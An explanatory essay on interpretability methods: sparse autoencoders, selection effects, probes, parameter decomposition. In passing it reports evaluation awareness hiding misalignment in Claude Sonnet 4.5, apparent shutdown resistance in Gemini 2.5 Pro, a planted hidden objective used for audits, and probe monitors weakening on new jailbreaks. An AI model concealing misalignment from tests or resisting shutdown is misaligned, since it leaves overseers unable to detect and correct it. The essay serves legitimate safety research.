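If researchers want to discover something, they don't need a representative set of components. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders are useful for finding unknown concepts even if they are poor tools for acting on known ones. In their main example, researchers want to know which properties of news headlines attract clicks:

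1. They train a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines.
2. They select the latents that best predict clicks.
3. A language model describes each one, which gives hypotheses such as "headlines that ask a question get more clicks".
4. They label headlines for the described property directly and test whether it predicts clicks.

The last step is a direct test that no longer depends on the latent, so it can reveal whether the latent missed half of the relevant headlines or had a wrong description. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods, and human raters found them more helpful.

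The test should use new headlines, because choosing the best latents from a large dictionary is a selection effect. Suppose a dictionary has 4,096 latents, none of them related to clicks. With a 5% significance threshold, about 205 will appear related by chance. If researchers retest those on new headlines, only about 10 will pass again.

Selection for legibility is also fairly harmless in steering (changing a model's activations to alter its output) and in building tools such as classifiers. Researchers can check directly whether the output changes or the classifier works, and a legible component that works doesn't need to be typical. Comparison with other methods will show if a component doesn't work.

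### Negative results on practical tasks

Sparse autoencoders have often done badly in such comparisons. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. Classifiers that used latents did worse on average than ones that used the original activations, including when training data was scarce or badly labelled. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how promising results misled the researchers several times, then disappeared once they found a strong alternative. If they had stopped earlier, they could have published a selected set of successes.

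Peng and colleagues also describe a study by Wu and colleagues that tested 500 concepts. Four simpler methods detected the concepts better than latents did. For steering, a written instruction and extra training each worked better than latents.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether dictionary latents could recognise harmful requests. The hardest prompts used kinds of jailbreak (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) that did not appear in the training data. On these prompts, a linear probe on the whole activation scored about 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A single latent could not fit even the training data, and groups of about 20 fitted it but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the dictionary on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The researchers had expected a few meaningful latents to cope better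 with new jailbreaks than the probe, which might learn irrelevant details.

The latents did help with discovery. One latent separated harmful from harmless prompts by responding to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected this flaw in the data. The correction also helped the linear probe, so the comparison understates what the latents contributed. The researchers thought they could have found the flaw in other ways with more time.

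These results led the team to give less priority to sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the end of 2025, the team says it spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction without knowing what a lower but non-zero error would make possible. It now recommends trying the simplest method first and using proxy tasks, which are measurable and chosen to track a goal that matters. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist shutdown in an experiment, the researchers read its written reasoning and found that its instructions conflicted. Once they stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

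The team still recommends sparse autoencoders for finding unexpected things. For anything researchers can already name, it advises building a dataset and studying that directly.

### The case for wanting more

A developer deciding whether to release a model may need to know that a certain danger is absent, which a list of discoveries can't show. Peng and colleagues suggest using sparse autoencoders to find undesirable behaviours that nobody had specified. Each confirmed behaviour would be valuable to know about, but the number found would only be a minimum, because the search could have missed others.

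*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it was good at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction that represented this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. One direction was enough to overturn the original result, but the researchers would have needed much closer to full coverage to establish that the model had no other hidden tendencies.

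*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that proxy tasks create their own selection effect. If researchers keep only the methods that beat simpler alternatives on a practical task, they may discard the work that explains the most. Anatomy would have done poorly if judged only by how many patients it cured in its first few years. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should still pursue open-ended research, but thinks too many already prefer it.

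Audits with a known answer can measure how much an investigation misses, which ordinary audits can't do because nobody knows how much there is to find. Anthropic's *Auditing hidden objectives* trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Four attempts give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Even if all four teams in such an exercise succeeded, the true rate could be around 50%. A planted objective may also be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident.

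### Random samples with exclusions reported

The simplest way to reduce selection is to draw components at random and publish the result for every one, including those nobody could describe. A sample of 100 gives a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, and a sample of 1,000 about 3. Labelling the components takes the most work. Language models can now do much of it, although their judgments need checking too.

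Researchers also have to report what they left out. Suppose they draw 1,000 latents, of which 650 are dead, and they can describe 250 of the remaining 350. They can then describe 71% of the live latents but only 25% of all the latents drawn.

To make latents searchable, Xu and colleagues collect the image patches that activate each one most, and they state clearly that they leave out any latent active in fewer than 64 different images. With a collection of 10,000 images, this rule would exclude every latent active in fewer than 0.64% of them. The rule is reasonable because a few patches are weak evidence of what a latent represents, but it removes rare concepts in particular.

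A uniform sample of latents can also misrepresent a network's activity. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case, which a small calculation illustrates. Suppose a dictionary has 100,000 latents, of which 98,000 are legible and each respond to one pair of words, while 2,000 are illegible and active on every token. A uniform sample would be about 98% legible. But if one word-pair latent is active on a typical token, only 1 in 2,001 active latents (0.05%) is legible. Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent by how often it is active. The uniform average is better for describing the dictionary, and the weighted average is better for describing what someone would see on ordinary text.

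A fair sample of one model's components represents only that model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that most circuit research examines a single model, often at a single stage of training. Extending the sample to models trained from different random starts would support broader claims, but training each extra model can require far more resources than labelling its components.

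### Rules fixed before the results

Random sampling is less useful when researchers want to study a particular behaviour. They can still decide in advance which components to test, how to measure them and what would count as failure. Eftekharizadeh (2026) did this in *What Would Falsify It?*, a study of whether models' explanations of their answers draw on the real causes of those answers.

In each trial, a language model answered a multiple-choice question that came with a misleading sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this sentence made the wrong option 64 to 68 percentage points more likely. The models then explained their answers and hardly ever mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the models nevertheless used their internal representation of the misleading sentence when generating these explanations.

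He divided the questions into three sets, one for developing methods, one for settling details such as which layer to use, and one for the final test, which he analysed only once. He also chose the layer that best represented the cue, rather than the layer where changing it had the largest effect.

In the most promising result, one direction in a model's activations predicted the cue very well, and changing the activations along it affected the explanation more than changing them along a random direction with similar geometry. Many studies would have stopped at that comparison, but Eftekharizadeh also ran a control that applied the same procedure to data with scrambled cue labels. The resulting direction reproduced 61–76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the expert had named. A fourth model passed the test on one measure, but the real and control changes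 differed in size, a problem he reported alongside the result.

He treats a failed test as showing only that a claim is "not established", because the explanation might depend on the cue through a different direction, a different layer or a nonlinear code. This standard is also right for claims of absence, because a search that finds nothing supports a conclusion only about the places it covered.

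Fixing the rules early has drawbacks. Researchers can't use the test questions to develop the method, and they need new data if they want to repair a poor design after seeing the final results. Fixed rules also suit confirmation better than exploration, which aims to notice things that no rule anticipated. A less demanding version is for outsiders to set the criteria. In *EIS XIII* (2024), Stephen Casper judged Anthropic's new sparse autoencoder paper against ten predictions he had published before it appeared, and concluded that it fell short of his expectations. Because he published the predictions first, he could not choose his standards to fit the paper, although the researchers could still select their examples.

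### Studying what the method leaves over

Researchers can also directly study the activity their method fails to capture, as Engels and colleagues did with reconstruction error. Smith and colleagues ran a more practical test, training one probe for harmful intent on the original activations and another on the autoencoder's reconstructions. Any difference in performance came from what the autoencoder had lost or distorted.

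| Dictionary | Loss of performance on familiar test prompts | Loss on prompts with new jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| *Gemma Scope* | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The missing activity seemed almost irrelevant on familiar prompts but mattered far more on unfamiliar ones, where a safety monitor most needs to work. The original dictionary lost about 27 times as much performance on unfamiliar prompts as on familiar ones.

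This approach shows that something useful is missing without anyone having to describe it. But researchers have to choose the task and collect labelled examples, so they can find only the losses they think to test for. A probe can also use information that the network ignores.

### Analysing whole populations

Population-level analysis avoids choosing individual components by studying patterns of activity across many units. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit of analysis as a hypothesis. Researchers who find a selective neuron should check whether the same information remains in the rest of the population, and if they find a pattern across a population, they should check whether a few neurons could account for it.

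In work on the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read out details of a task after excluding every neuron that was individually selective for those details. In another experiment, mice prepared a movement and waited for a signal to make it. Briefly silencing one side of a motor area disturbed the population's activity, but it soon returned to its earlier pattern. When researchers silenced both sides, the activity did not recover by the end of the waiting period. Each side could apparently restore the other, and a description of individual neurons on one side would have missed this.

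Population methods also have selection effects. Lampinen and colleagues showed that the common methods favour patterns with high variance. A pattern spread over thousands of units may also be harder to explain than a single latent. Population methods are most useful for checking whether an account of a few components has left out something large.

### Accounting for all the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from a network's weights instead of its activations. Researchers try to split the weights into simple components that add up to the original weights, with as few components as possible used on any one input. Whatever the researchers can't explain stays in the decomposition as components without a known role, unlike a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error, which falls outside the autoencoder's features.

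A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows the idea. Its weights form a small table, which is the sum of two simpler ones, A and B:

| | Weights for output 1 | Weights for output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Component A | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Component B | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

The layer maps the input (1, 1) to (4, 4), which comes entirely from A, and the input (1, −1) to (2, −2), which comes entirely from B. The weights could also be divided by input coordinate, with one component holding the weights 3 and 1 for the first coordinate and the other holding 1 and 3 for the second. These components add up to the same layer, but each of the two inputs would need both of them. The preference for few components per input therefore selects A and B.

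Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a version of this method in 2025 and recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including one with features in superposition. This version required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. A later version by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey reduced both problems and worked on somewhat larger networks. These tests show that the method can find the right parts in networks whose mechanisms are already known, but they don't show how legible the parts of a large language model would be.

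A complete decomposition would make some claims of absence easier to assess, because researchers could state what share of the components they had explained. That share could still be misleading, because a component with small weights might control an important behaviour, just as a signal with little variance can. If a mechanism responds only to a secret phrase that never appears in the data, the decomposition will still include its weights, but the method will have no examples from which to work out what they do.
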